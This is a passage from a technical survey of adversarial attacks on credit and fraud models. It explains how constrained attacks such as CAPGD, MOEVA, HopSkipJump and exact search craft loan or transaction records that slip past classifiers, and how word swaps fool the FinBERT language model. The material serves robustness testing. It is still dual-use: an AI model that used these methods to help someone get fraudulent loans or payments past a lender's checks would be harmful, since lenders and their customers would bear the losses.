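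LowProFool starts from the original record and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers this sum, clipping each feature to its range in the data. It returns the record with the smallest weighted change among those that changed the decision. Ballet and colleagues found that its changes were, on average, 1.7 times as long as DeepFool's but smaller once weighted. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, the weighted change was 60% of DeepFool's.

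The weights came from each feature's correlation with the outcome, as a stand-in for expert judgement. No loan officer looked at the results. The method also enforces only range rules, which mattered a great deal when later researchers tested it on data with relations between features.

### A penalty for broken rules

Constrained PGD (C-PGD), from *A Unified Framework*, builds the rules into the quantity that the attack maximises. It translates each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows as the record moves further from satisfying it:

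- An equation $a=b$ has the penalty $|a-b|$.
- An inequality $a \le b$ has the penalty $\max(0, a-b)$.
- If two rules must both hold, the attack adds their penalties.
- If either of two rules is enough, it takes the smaller penalty.

The loan after PGD has a term of 37 months, so the rule "36 or 60 months" gives a penalty of min(1, 23) = 1. It has 11.5 open accounts out of 10.8 ever opened, which adds 0.7. The instalment is about $15 away from the formula, so that rule adds 15. (Software would calculate the penalties on scaled features, so that dollars don't outweigh everything else.) C-PGD then follows the gradient of

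$$\ell(f(x'),y) - \sum_i \text{penalty}_i(x')$$

so that each step tries to fool the model and obey the rules at once. Some penalties have shapes that are difficult to follow with a gradient. C-PGD leaves those out of the sum and corrects the affected fields directly at each step.

On 4,000 Lending Club loans that had ended in default, C-PGD produced valid records within the budget for 61.7% and fooled the network on 22.0%, but did both for only 9.85%. If the two outcomes were unrelated, about 13.6% of the records would have achieved both, so achieving one seems to make the other less likely. Doubling the number of steps from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the rate of achieving both only to 10.75%.

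### Repair with an adaptive step size

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), kept the penalties and changed how the attack moves. Their version, Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD), works as follows:

1. Start once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a gradient step on the loss minus the penalties, and project the result back to the budget.
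3. Combine the new step with part of the previous one (75% and 25%), so that the attack keeps some momentum.
4. Repair equations by overwriting the field on the left with the value calculated from the right. The instalment, for example, takes the value that the amount, rate and term imply.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if progress has stalled.

The step size starts at $2\epsilon$. At each checkpoint, CAPGD halves it if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved and the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged. With ten steps, the first three checkpoints come after steps 3, 5 and 6. An attack that jumps back and forth between two points, as BIM did with the large step in the income example, would therefore start taking shorter steps.

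*Constrained Adaptive Attack* also tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. On the Lending Club data, one network, TabNet, caught 6.3% of defaults under the full attack and 30.4% without the repair. Removing the repair made almost no difference on datasets of phishing links and hospital patients, whose rules are simpler. For TabTransformer, removing the adaptive step size mattered more than removing the repair, raising the share of defaults caught from 27.1% to 44.4%.

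The repair doesn't guarantee a valid record. It handles equations with a single field on the left, but correcting that field can break an inequality that also involves it. Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, used the sum of squared errors to measure how far attacked Lending Club records were from satisfying six relations. The average was 29.9 for plain PGD, 14.3 for C-PGD and 157.8 for CAPGD, the attack that fooled the model most often.

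Because the errors are squared, a few records with very large errors could account for much of CAPGD's average, and many of the others may still be valid. Dogoulis and colleagues reduced the average to 1.8 by alternating PGD steps with repairs by a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noisy records back into realistic ones. Their attack fooled the model less often than CAPGD did, and not all of its records satisfied the relations exactly. A tester therefore needs to check every record again at the end, whichever repair method the attack uses.

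### Adding an evolutionary search

MOEVA, which *A Unified Framework* introduced alongside C-PGD under the name MoEvA2, needs no gradient. It keeps a population of candidate records and improves it over many generations:

1. Fill the population with copies of the original record, which is valid.
2. Create new candidates by combining stretches of features from two existing ones.
3. Change some of the features that the attacker controls at random, within their ranges.
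4. Score every candidate on three measures: the probability the model gives to "default", the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken rules.
5. Keep the candidates that no other candidate beats on all three measures, fill any remaining places with the next best, and repeat.

The search can pass through candidates that break a rule or fail to fool the model, as long as they are good in some other respect. In the 2021 test it succeeded on 97.5% of the loans, compared with C-PGD's 9.85%. However, in the 2024 paper's settings, MOEVA creates 100 new candidates in each of 100 generations, so it queries the model about 10,000 times per loan. This is practical only for a bank testing its own model.

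The Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs CAPGD first, then MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues tested it on five types of neural network, with an L2 budget of 0.5. They attacked only defaulted loans that the network had flagged correctly, which matches what a risky borrower would want. They counted an invalid record as a failed attack.

The middle columns below show the percentage of all defaulted loans that each network still caught. The success rate is the share of loans caught before the attack that CAA then got past the network.

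| Network | No attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | CAA success rate | Time for MOEVA / CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 89% | 124 s / 83 s |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 100% | 50 s / 10 s |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 96% | 49 s / 13 s |
| STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 19% | 60 s / 57 s |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 99% | 68 s / 23 s |

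CAPGD alone took between one and five seconds. CAA saves the most time when CAPGD succeeds on most loans by itself, as it did with RLN. CAPGD and the slower search also succeed on different records. CAPGD did much better on VIME, while the search did better on TabTransformer and TabNet.

STG was the exception, since CAA changed only about a fifth of its correct decisions. This network learns to ignore some of its inputs, which would explain the result if those include the fields that an attacker can change most easily, but the paper doesn't test this. CAA lowered the share of defaults that STG caught to 38.5% with a budget of 1.0, but only to 48.9% with a budget of 5.0. As with BIM's falling success rates at large budgets, the attack must have missed records that it could have found. The paper warns that range limits and relations can conflict when the budget is large, which leads to invalid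 records.

C-PGD and LowProFool did far worse in the same test. C-PGD changed none of the networks' decisions on Lending Club loans. LowProFool lowered TabTransformer's figure by 0.3 percentage points and left the other four unchanged. It had done well on credit data in its inventors' own tests, but those didn't check relations between features.

The comparison was probably unfair to C-PGD, though. Each gradient attack except LowProFool had only ten steps, whereas C-PGD had taken 1,000 in the 2021 paper. C-PGD shortens its steps on a fixed schedule with seven stages. With ten steps, the published formula makes each step a tenth as long as the one before, starting at $0.1\epsilon$. If the steps have those lengths, together they cover only about 11% of the budget. CAPGD is clearly stronger at ten steps, but the test can't show how much of its lead would remain if C-PGD had a suitable schedule.

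### Tabular foundation models

The same attacks work on tabular foundation models. A developer trains such a model on many artificial tables. To use it, a bank gives it past loans with known outcomes, called the context, and a new application. The model predicts the new application's outcome from these examples without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. The attacker knew the model's parameters and its context. The data and rules came from TabularBench, a public benchmark that combines datasets with lists of rules, rule-aware attacks and a ranking of neural networks for tables. Its datasets cover phishing, network attacks, malware and hospital patients as well as Lending Club loans.

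| Model | Defaults caught, no attack | After CAPGD | After CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% |
| TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that foundation models are generally more vulnerable than the best specialised models, and contrast these figures with 52.6% for STG. But the other four specialised networks caught 0% to 5.6% of defaults after CAA in the same experiment, so both foundation models were more robust than most of the specialised networks on loan data.

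An attacker may not need access to the foundation model. When the researchers altered loans to fool VIME, an ordinary network, and gave them to the foundation models, TabPFNv2 caught 9.9% of the defaults and TabICL 8.8%. Attacking the foundation models directly was about as effective. Loans altered to fool TabPFNv2 were much less effective against VIME, which caught 47.5% of the defaults. A lender that keeps its foundation model secret would therefore gain little protection if an attacker could get similar loan data and train a substitute.

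The researchers also used the context to defend the model. They replaced loans in it with attacked versions that kept their correct outcomes. This raised the share of defaults caught under attack from 9.9% to as much as 41.2% without changing the model's parameters.

### Four ways to run the same test

FraudBench compares what happens when a tester handles validity in four different ways. Zeng and colleagues kept the data, the neural network and the budget of 0.1 the same, and changed only the treatment of rules and control:

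- With no rules, the attack can change every column freely.
- With filtering, the tester runs that same attack and afterwards discards every invalid record.
- With repair, the attack corrects selected fields after each of its ten steps. On Lending Club data it recalculates the instalment, and on the payment datasets it restores the one-hot categories.
- With repair plus a mask, the attack also leaves alone every field that the attacker can't control.

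CAPGD generated the attacks in all four cases. It can normally handle rules itself, so the tiny number of valid records in the first case suggests that the researchers ran it there without a list of rules.

The table gives averages over three runs. A valid flip is a record that satisfies every rule on the list and changes the network's decision. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, and Sparkov contains simulated card payments.

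| Dataset | Treatment | Robust PR-AUC | Valid records | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | No rules | 0.105 | 0.1% | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | Filtering | 0.306 | 99.8% | 3.7 |
| Lending Club | Repair | 0.105 | 77.6% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club | Repair plus mask | 0.105 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | No rules | 0.075 | 0% | 0.0 |
| IEEE-CIS | Filtering | 0.433 | 100% | 0.0 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repair | 0.079 | 45.3% | 93.7 |
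| IEEE-CIS | Repair plus mask | 0.412 | 100% | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | No rules | 0.005 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Sparkov | Filtering | 0.626 | 100% | 0.0 |
| Sparkov | Repair | 0.440 | 100% | 17.0 |
| Sparkov | Repair plus mask | 0.501 | 100% | 13.0 |

Filtering out invalid records after an attack understates how vulnerable the Lending Club model is. After filtering, fewer than four valid flips remain and the PR-AUC is 0.306, compared with 0.308 before any attack. An attack that recalculates the instalment as it goes finds thousands of valid flips. Filtering measures only how rarely an attack that ignores the rules produces a valid record by chance. A loan applicant has no reason to use such an attack, because the lender's own form would calculate the instalment.

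The PR-AUC after filtering is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it as a score on the valid attacked records, but IEEE-CIS and Sparkov had none. Their scores of 0.433 and 0.626 exactly match the network's scores before the attack. The benchmark apparently replaced the invalid records with the originals, so the score mostly measures performance without an attack.

The 2,832 valid flips are about a tenth of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. The attack was untargeted, so not all the flips are bad loans that it got approved. Some of the new decisions may be right, because borrowers can change the loan amount and a smaller loan may be easier to repay.

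The published procedure can also push the instalment outside the budget, because it recalculates the instalment after projecting the record back to the budget. In the invented loan above, cutting the amount by $900 lowers the instalment by about $30, but the budget allows a change of only $26. Some of the valid flips may therefore involve a slightly larger change than the attack without rules could make. CAA avoids this problem by checking the distance again at the end.

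### Why the mask has opposite effects

Adding the mask raised the number of valid flips on Lending Club data from 2,071 to 2,832 but cut it from 93.7 to 4.3 on IEEE-CIS. The increase seems odd because the mask leaves the attacker fewer fields to change. The total number of flips, including invalid ones, explains it, and can be calculated from the share of flips that Zeng and colleagues report as valid.

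| Dataset | Treatment | All flips | Share valid | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | Repair | about 2,830 | 73.2% | 2,071.0 |
| Lending Club | Repair plus mask | 2,832.3 | 100% | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repair | about 198 | 47.4% | 93.7 |
| IEEE-CIS | Repair plus mask | 4.3 | 100% | 4.3 |

A mask stops the attack from breaking rules that involve only frozen fields, so a larger share of the flips are valid. It also leaves the attack fewer fields for fooling the model, which can reduce the total number of flips.

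On Lending Club data, changing only the fields that borrowers can influence, such as income, loan amount and term, flipped about as many decisions as changing all the fields. Repairing records without the mask had corrected the instalment but left other relations broken, with some records having more open accounts than accounts ever opened. Once the mask froze the credit-bureau fields, which borrowers can't change, those relations stayed intact and every flip was valid.

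On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 to 4.3. Many of the dataset's 392 original columns are internal features whose meaning is not public, and the network relied heavily on columns that the mask froze. PR-AUC shows the same pattern. With the mask, it recovered to 0.412 on IEEE-CIS, close to the 0.433 before the attack, but stayed at 0.105 on Lending Club data.

The low figure for IEEE-CIS depends on the mask being right. Zeng and colleagues call their mask conservative. It freezes the opaque internal features, on the assumption that a fraudster can't change them. But some internal features in a payment system summarise the customer's own behaviour, such as the number of payments in the past hour. A fraudster can't edit that number directly but can change it by waiting. If the frozen columns include such features, the true number of possible attacks is higher than 4.3.

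### Categories that never change

In these tests, the budget also rules out some of the simplest false entries, such as a different card network. Suppose a card's network is Visa, with 1 in the Visa column and 0 in the others. With a budget of 0.1 per column, the Visa value can't fall below 0.9 and no other value can rise above 0.1. FraudBench's repair then sets the largest value to 1, which is always the Visa value. As long as the category columns keep their 0–1 scale, as the paper's description implies, the repair makes the record valid by restoring the original category after every step.

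The L2 budgets have the same effect. Switching from one category to another changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41). *A Unified Framework* allows a total distance of 0.2 on its loan data, and the main tests of CAA allow 0.5. If CAA's tests use the same 0–1 scale, neither budget permits a single switch, even though MOEVA's search could easily make one.

A borrower who wants a loan for a holiday can easily write "home improvement" on the form. To include this lie in the test, a tester would have to limit only the numerical fields by distance and give categories a separate allowance, such as one change of category per application.

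## Testing tree ensembles, which give no useful gradient

PGD and similar attacks need a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, as a neural network's does. Many fraud and credit models are tree ensembles instead. Zeng and colleagues include one type, XGBoost, in their benchmark because such models are still common in working fraud systems.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record. Each test compares one feature with a fixed threshold, and the last result leads to a number called a leaf value. XGBoost and CatBoost are programs for gradient boosting, which trains hundreds of small trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The finished model adds up one leaf value from every tree and converts the sum into a probability. The "gradient" in the name measures how the loss changes with the model's output during training, whereas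 PGD requires a gradient that measures how the loss changes with the applicant's data.

### Why PGD does nothing

An invented tree for loan applicants has two questions:

1. Is the debt-to-income ratio above 40%? If it is, the default probability is 30%.
2. If it isn't, has the applicant been in her job for less than 12 months? If she has, the probability is 18%, and otherwise it is 8%.

The bank declines every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. One applicant has been in her job for 30 months, earns €3,000 a month and pays €1,215 a month on her debts. Her debt-to-income ratio is 40.5%, so the tree gives her a 30% chance of default and the bank declines her.

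The tree would give the same 30% estimate if her ratio were 40.4% or 45%. The slope of the loss is therefore zero for both features, so FGSM and BIM return her original record, no matter how many steps they take. But if she states an income of €3,040, her ratio falls to 39.97%, the estimate drops to 8% and the bank approves the loan.

A random start can make PGD look as if it works. Suppose the ratio has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and the budget is 0.1 standard deviations, so the attack can start anywhere between 39.5% and 41.5%. It has a 25% chance of starting at 40% or below, where the bank approves her. The gradient steps that follow contribute nothing, so the test only measures the effect of random noise.

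An ensemble of hundreds of trees has many more thresholds than a single tree, but its output is still flat between them. If the ensemble has the same AUC before and after PGD, the attack did nothing, so the result isn't evidence of robustness. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't count their CAPGD runs on XGBoost as robustness results.

Attacks that estimate the gradient from a model's scores can also fail on tree ensembles. Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO) changes a feature slightly and calculates a slope from the change in score. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026), ZOO changed none of a CatBoost model's decisions on 1,000 records, while other attacks on the same model changed most of them. ZOO probably failed because the score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, which a slight change rarely causes.

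### Attacking a copy

An attacker can instead train a neural network on similar data, attack that network with PGD and submit the altered records to the tree ensemble. The attacker needs to query the bank's model while preparing the attack only if the training data has no outcomes and the attacker uses the model's decisions as labels.

The altered records may not fool the trees, because a network can respond to changes that cross none of the trees' thresholds. For an applicant with a ratio of 43%, lowering it to 41% might get the network's approval, but the invented tree's output would stay at 30%. Records that do fool the trees show a real weakness in the tree model, but a failed attempt may only mean that the copy was poor. The attacker can also use another tree ensemble as the copy and attack it with one of the methods below, with no limit on queries.

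In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony altered 44 fraudulent transactions to fool their copy of a fraud model, then submitted them to the real system, which was in live use. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original transaction and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few trials, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. The group withheld details of the system and the changes for confidentiality, so outsiders can't judge how realistic the altered transactions were.

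### Random search on scores

Square Attack needs the model's scores but no gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images. Under an L∞ limit it works roughly as follows:

1. Move every feature to one end of its allowance, $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, at random.
2. Choose a block of features and move it to a randomly chosen end.
3. Query the model, and keep the change only if it reduces the lead of the correct answer.
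4. Repeat with smaller and smaller blocks, and stop when the decision changes or the queries run out.

This method suits trees better than PGD because each move covers the full budget and can cross thresholds that a small step would miss. The applicant's ratio starts at either 39.5% or 41.5%, so the first query has a 50% chance of finding an approval. The published schedule allows 10,000 queries per input, but an easy record needs far fewer.

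The search can still miss adversarial inputs on trees. If the decision changes only when two features move together, moving either one alone may leave the score unchanged, and the attack then discards the move. It also tries only the two ends of each feature's allowed range, while a tree can give its lowest score somewhere in between. Blocks are also less useful in tables than in images. In an image, a block is a square of neighbouring pixels, which image networks process together, but neighbouring columns in a loan table may be unrelated.

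### Searching with decisions only

The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump need even less information, because they use only the model's decision. Both start from a record that already gets the decision the attacker wants and move it towards the original record. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) developed HopSkipJump. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes it as an improvement on the Boundary Attack.

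HopSkipJump first adds random noise to the original record until the model's decision changes. It then uses binary search, which repeatedly tests the midpoint between an approved and a declined record. Suppose the applicant was declined with a ratio of 40.5%, and the attack has found an approved version of the record with a ratio of 30%. The model also approves the first midpoint, 35.25%, so the search continues between 35.25% and 40.5%. After seven queries, the search has narrowed the cut-off to between 39.93% and 40.01%.

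With many features, the attack also has to find out in which direction the boundary lies. It tests $B$ small random changes around the boundary point and averages them:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b$$

Here $u_b$ is a random direction, and $\phi_b$ is +1 if the model approves the changed record and −1 if it declines it. The average points towards approval, so the attack steps that way, searches back towards the original record for a closer boundary point, and repeats. The Boundary Attack skips the averaging and tries random moves along the boundary, so it usually needs more queries. With 100 random directions and ten binary-search steps in each of 50 rounds, HopSkipJump would send 5,500 queries for one record.

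These attacks work on trees because the model's decision still changes at a threshold, even though the score is flat on both sides. But like DeepFool and C&W, they search for the smallest successful change instead of staying within a budget. If the smallest change they find is five standard deviations, they return it as a success unless the tester adds a limit.

### Exact search

A bank that has its own model can calculate exactly the smallest change to an input that alters the model's decision, using a method from Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. If the trees contain $K$ different thresholds for a feature, these divide its values into $K+1$ intervals, and moving the feature within an interval doesn't affect the model's output. Finding the smallest change therefore only requires choosing an interval for each feature and taking the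 value in it closest to the original.

The method writes this choice as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the invented tree, let $p_1$ be 1 if the ratio is at most 40%, and let $p_2$ be 1 if the time in the job is less than 12 months. The variables $l_1$, $l_2$ and $l_3$ show which of the three leaves the record reaches. The applicant would have to lower her ratio by 0.05 standard deviations to make $p_1$ equal 1. If the standard deviation of time in the job is 60 months, making $p_2$ equal 1 takes a change of about 0.30. The program is then

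$$\begin{aligned}
\min\ & 0.05\,p_1 + 0.30\,p_2\\
\text{subject to}\ & l_1+l_2+l_3=1,\quad l_2+l_3=p_1,\quad l_2\le p_2,\quad l_3\le 1-p_2,\\
& 0.30\,l_1+0.18\,l_2+0.08\,l_3\le 0.20
\end{aligned}$$

The first line of constraints makes the leaves agree with the answers, and the last constraint requires approval. The solution is $p_1=1$ and $p_2=0$, so the applicant changes only her ratio, by 0.05. A boosted model needs more variables of the same kind, and its last constraint adds the leaf values of all the trees.

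*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) points out that if the solver proves there is no solution, no adversarial example exists under the stated constraints. None of the other methods can prove this. The program can include rules for valid records, such as allowing exactly one category per group. The instalment formula is harder to include because it isn't linear. Once the rate and term are fixed, however, the instalment is a constant multiple of the loan amount, which a solver can handle with some extra variables.

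Finding the smallest change can take a lot of computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The solver handled their ordinary models in acceptable time, but it was still running after a day on one they had trained to resist attacks. They also offer a faster method that repeatedly changes the single most useful feature, but it may not find the smallest change.

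Their experiments used images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, and no bank data. On every distance measure, smaller changes fooled boosted trees and random forests, which combine separately trained trees, than any other model tested. The exact method shows that they were more fragile than the linear models. The comparison with the neural network is less certain because the network's figures came from gradient attacks, which may have missed smaller changes.

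| Method | What the attacker needs | Queries to the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a copy | Similar data with outcomes | None while preparing the attack |
| Square Attack | Scores | Up to 10,000 per record in the published schedule |
| MOEVA | Scores and the rules for valid records | About 10,000 per record |
| Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Decisions | Often thousands per record |
| Exact search | Every threshold and leaf value | None, but the solver may run for more than a day |

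A bank can use any of these methods against its own model. An outsider would have to get thousands of queries past a live system's limits or rely on a copy of the model.

### Using the bank's threshold

Attack software written for images commonly sets the decision threshold at a probability of 0.5, but banks often use a much lower one. Before their production test, Cartella and colleagues found that this mismatch alone could make an attack fail completely.

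Researchers trained XGBoost on the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 loan applications, 300 of them risky. On the validation data, a cut-off of 0.5 caught only 38.1% of the risky applications. They lowered it to 0.192, which caught 95.2% but raised many false alarms. They ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO on the 82 risky applications in the test set that the model had flagged.

With the software's default settings, all three attacks had a success rate of 0%. They stopped once an application's risk score fell below 0.5, but the model rejected any application scoring above 0.192. When the attacks used the model's real cut-off, all three reached 100%. Square Attack as published has the same problem, because it stops when the model's most probable answer changes.

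The 100% success rate can also mislead. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from an accepted record, and the experiment set no upper limit on the change, so they should almost always succeed. The size and type of the changes are more informative. Without rules for valid records, 87.0% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic, compared with 47.6% for the Boundary Attack and 1.6% for ZOO. When the group corrected invalid values during the attack, none remained and all three attacks still succeeded every time.

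The group also assumed that staff check ten of the 20 fields, and changed the distance measure so that altering those fields counted as a larger change. The Boundary Attack then altered fewer than three checked fields per application, down from about seven. In one application, ZOO lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127 by changing only the status of the applicant's checking account. A bank that holds the account would know the true status, so whether this attack is possible depends on where the applicant banks.

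ZOO succeeded here but failed on CatBoost. The size of its trial changes may explain the difference, since larger changes cross more of the trees' split thresholds, but neither paper tests this.

### Attacks with feature rules

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that researchers had added validity rules to far fewer gradient-free attacks than gradient-based ones, and that it remains unclear what makes such attacks effective on realistic tables. Two papers from 2025 and 2026 combine decision-only search with validity rules.

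The attack in *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) keeps numbers within range, rounds them where necessary and switches categories only to other valid ones. It finds the decision boundary by binary search, then moves the altered features back towards their original values one at a time as long as the decision stays wrong. On a dataset of credit-card applications, it succeeded against XGBoost on 95.84% of records and against CatBoost on 96.05%. The other four datasets are unrelated to banking and cover forest types, Titanic passengers, a balance scale and tic-tac-toe.

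The paper calls the attack query-efficient because it takes at most ten iterations, but one iteration can take several queries, and on the credit data both models needed all ten iterations on average. The attack also ranks features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and calculating them normally takes many more model outputs. The reported success rates don't show how far the attack moved the records, so a bank can't compare them with results at a budget of 0.1.

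Silva and colleagues tested a CatBoost model that classified network traffic, not bank data, using two numerical and two categorical features. Without rules to keep values valid, HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's decisions, but it produced values as high as 247,739 in category columns that can contain only 0 or 1. With the rules, it changed 42.9%. The researchers applied the rules only after the attack had finished, which probably undid some successful attacks. A method that made valid changes from the start, based on patterns in the data, changed 89.2% of decisions and took less than a second, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

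### XGBoost in FraudBench

Zeng and colleagues ran Square Attack with a budget of 0.1 on a neural network, on XGBoost and on an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression. The table shows PR-AUC after the attack, first with no rules and then after filtering out invalid records.

| Dataset | Network, no rules | XGBoost, no rules | Ensemble, no rules | Network, filtered | XGBoost, filtered | Ensemble, filtered |
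|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (2013) | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.728 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.063 | 0.432 | 0.548 | 0.516 |
| Lending Club | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.139 | 0.305 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.074 | 0.625 | 0.678 | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the neural network ranks first with no rules and last after filtering, while XGBoost moves from last to first. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the choice of protocol can change which model a bank selects.

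XGBoost probably ranks first after filtering because it detects fraud better in the first place, so the ranking doesn't show that it resists valid attacks better. As with CAPGD, the filtered scores seem to measure mostly how the models perform without an attack. On the three datasets with rules, the neural network's filtered scores are within 0.003 of its scores before any attack. Only 3.2% of the attacked IEEE-CIS records were valid for XGBoost, so filtering removed nearly all of the attack. A fair comparison would require attacking XGBoost with the rules built into the search, which the benchmark never did.

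Impossible category values may also explain some of XGBoost's poor result on IEEE-CIS with no rules. Kantchelian and colleagues note that tree software generally places the threshold for a 0–1 column at 0.5, though this depends on the program. With a threshold of 0.5, changing the Visa column from 1 to 0.9 has no effect. If the program instead checks whether the value is below 1, the same change makes the model treat the card as non-Visa.

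### Square Attack and HopSkipJump disagree

Zeng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on XGBoost, but only partially because it takes so much computing time.

| Dataset | PR-AUC after Square Attack | PR-AUC after HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments (2013) | 0.774 | 0.002 | 3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.037 | 0.060 | 2 |
| Lending Club | 0.179 | 0.185 | 1 |

On the card data, Square Attack changed fewer than one decision per run on average, while HopSkipJump reduced XGBoost's score to 0.0017, about the level of guessing. These results don't establish that Square Attack missed a serious weakness, because the paper gives a budget of 0.1 for Square Attack but no distance or query limit for HopSkipJump.

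If HopSkipJump had no distance limit, it could have changed frauds enough to look like ordinary payments, and vice versa. That would ruin the ranking of any useful model, and we could learn little about small changes from the PR-AUC of 0.002. If its changes did stay within 0.1, the score of 0.774 under Square Attack overstates the model's robustness, perhaps because that attack got stuck where the trees' output is flat. The other two datasets don't show which explanation is right, since the attacks gave similar results there and HopSkipJump was slightly weaker.

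A tester could measure the largest feature change in each HopSkipJump record and count only records where it is within 0.1 as successes. The test set contains only about ten frauds, so exact search on each may also be practical, and it would show how many could evade the model within the budget.

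## Gradient attacks on text and transaction sequences

Banks use neural networks to analyze headlines, company reports and card-payment histories. Unlike tree ensembles, these networks have useful gradients, but a tester can't change a word or a type of purchase by a small amount, the way they could raise a loan amount by 1%. Gradient attacks on such data instead change the numbers that represent words or purchase types inside the network. A realistic attack then has to turn the changed numbers back into real words or purchase types.

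### Changing the numbers behind the words

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned during training. FinBERT, a version of the 2018 language model BERT, classifies financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Its vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, each with an embedding of 768 numbers.

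BIM and PGD apply their usual steps to the embeddings rather than the text, treating them like the fields of a loan record. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current word was at (0.2, 0.5), and the gradient of the loss there was (0.8, −0.6). With a budget of 0.1, the attack would move the embedding to (0.3, 0.4). If the nearest other word was at (0.4, 0.3), the result would be halfway between the two words and match neither. With a smaller budget, rounding to the nearest word would restore the original, just as FraudBench's repair step always restored the Visa category. In a real model, 30,522 embeddings are scattered across 768 dimensions, so an altered embedding almost never matches one of them.

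The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is also harder to interpret for embeddings, which have no natural unit, than for a loan record, where 0.1 standard deviations might mean €2,000 of income. A tester can set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the typical distance between a token and its nearest neighbour, but the choice of distance measure matters a great deal. For example, an L∞ budget of 0.01 lets each of an embedding's 768 numbers change by 0.01, which can move the token a straight-line distance of up to about 0.28.

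Budgets aren't comparable between models either. Suppose a developer doubles every number in the embedding table and halves the weights that the next layer applies to them. The model gives the same answers, but an attacker needs twice the budget to change them.

BIM on embeddings tests a model's internal stability, because someone who writes a headline can choose only its words. It can help a developer find sentences that the model classifies with little margin, or produce examples for adversarial training. Its success rate doesn't estimate how often a writer could fool the model. A failed attack doesn't rule out successful word swaps, because a single swap can move an embedding much further than the perturbation budget allows.

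### Using the gradient to choose real words

A gradient can also rank replacements from the vocabulary. For a current word with embedding $e$, a candidate with embedding $e'$ and a gradient $g$, the score is

$$(e' - e)\cdot g$$

This score estimates how much the swap would raise the loss. In the two-number example, the candidate at (0.4, 0.3) changes the embedding by (0.2, −0.2) and scores 0.2 × 0.8 + (−0.2) × (−0.6) = 0.28. A second candidate at (0.1, 0.1) changes it by (−0.1, −0.4) and scores −0.08 + 0.24 = 0.16, so the attack would try the first candidate first.

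One gradient calculation is enough to score every possible single swap. For a sentence of 20 tokens, FinBERT's vocabulary allows about 610,000 of them. A full attack then works as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient for each token in the sentence.
2. Score all replacements and keep the best few.
3. Put each one into the sentence and query the model for the actual loss.
4. Discard swaps that change the meaning or break the grammar.
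5. Make the best remaining swap, and repeat until the decision changes or the allowed number of swaps runs out.

The third step is necessary because the score is accurate only if the loss changes in a straight line. A swap is a large jump, and the slope of the loss may change considerably along the way. The candidate that scored 0.28 might raise the loss by only 0.05, while the other raises it by 0.20.

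Checking that a replacement word preserves the sentence's meaning matters just as much. The most effective way to stop a classifier labelling "profits rose" as positive is probably to replace "rose" with "fell". The classifier would then be right to change its answer, so the new sentence wouldn't be an adversarial example.

### TextFooler and PGD-BERT-Attack

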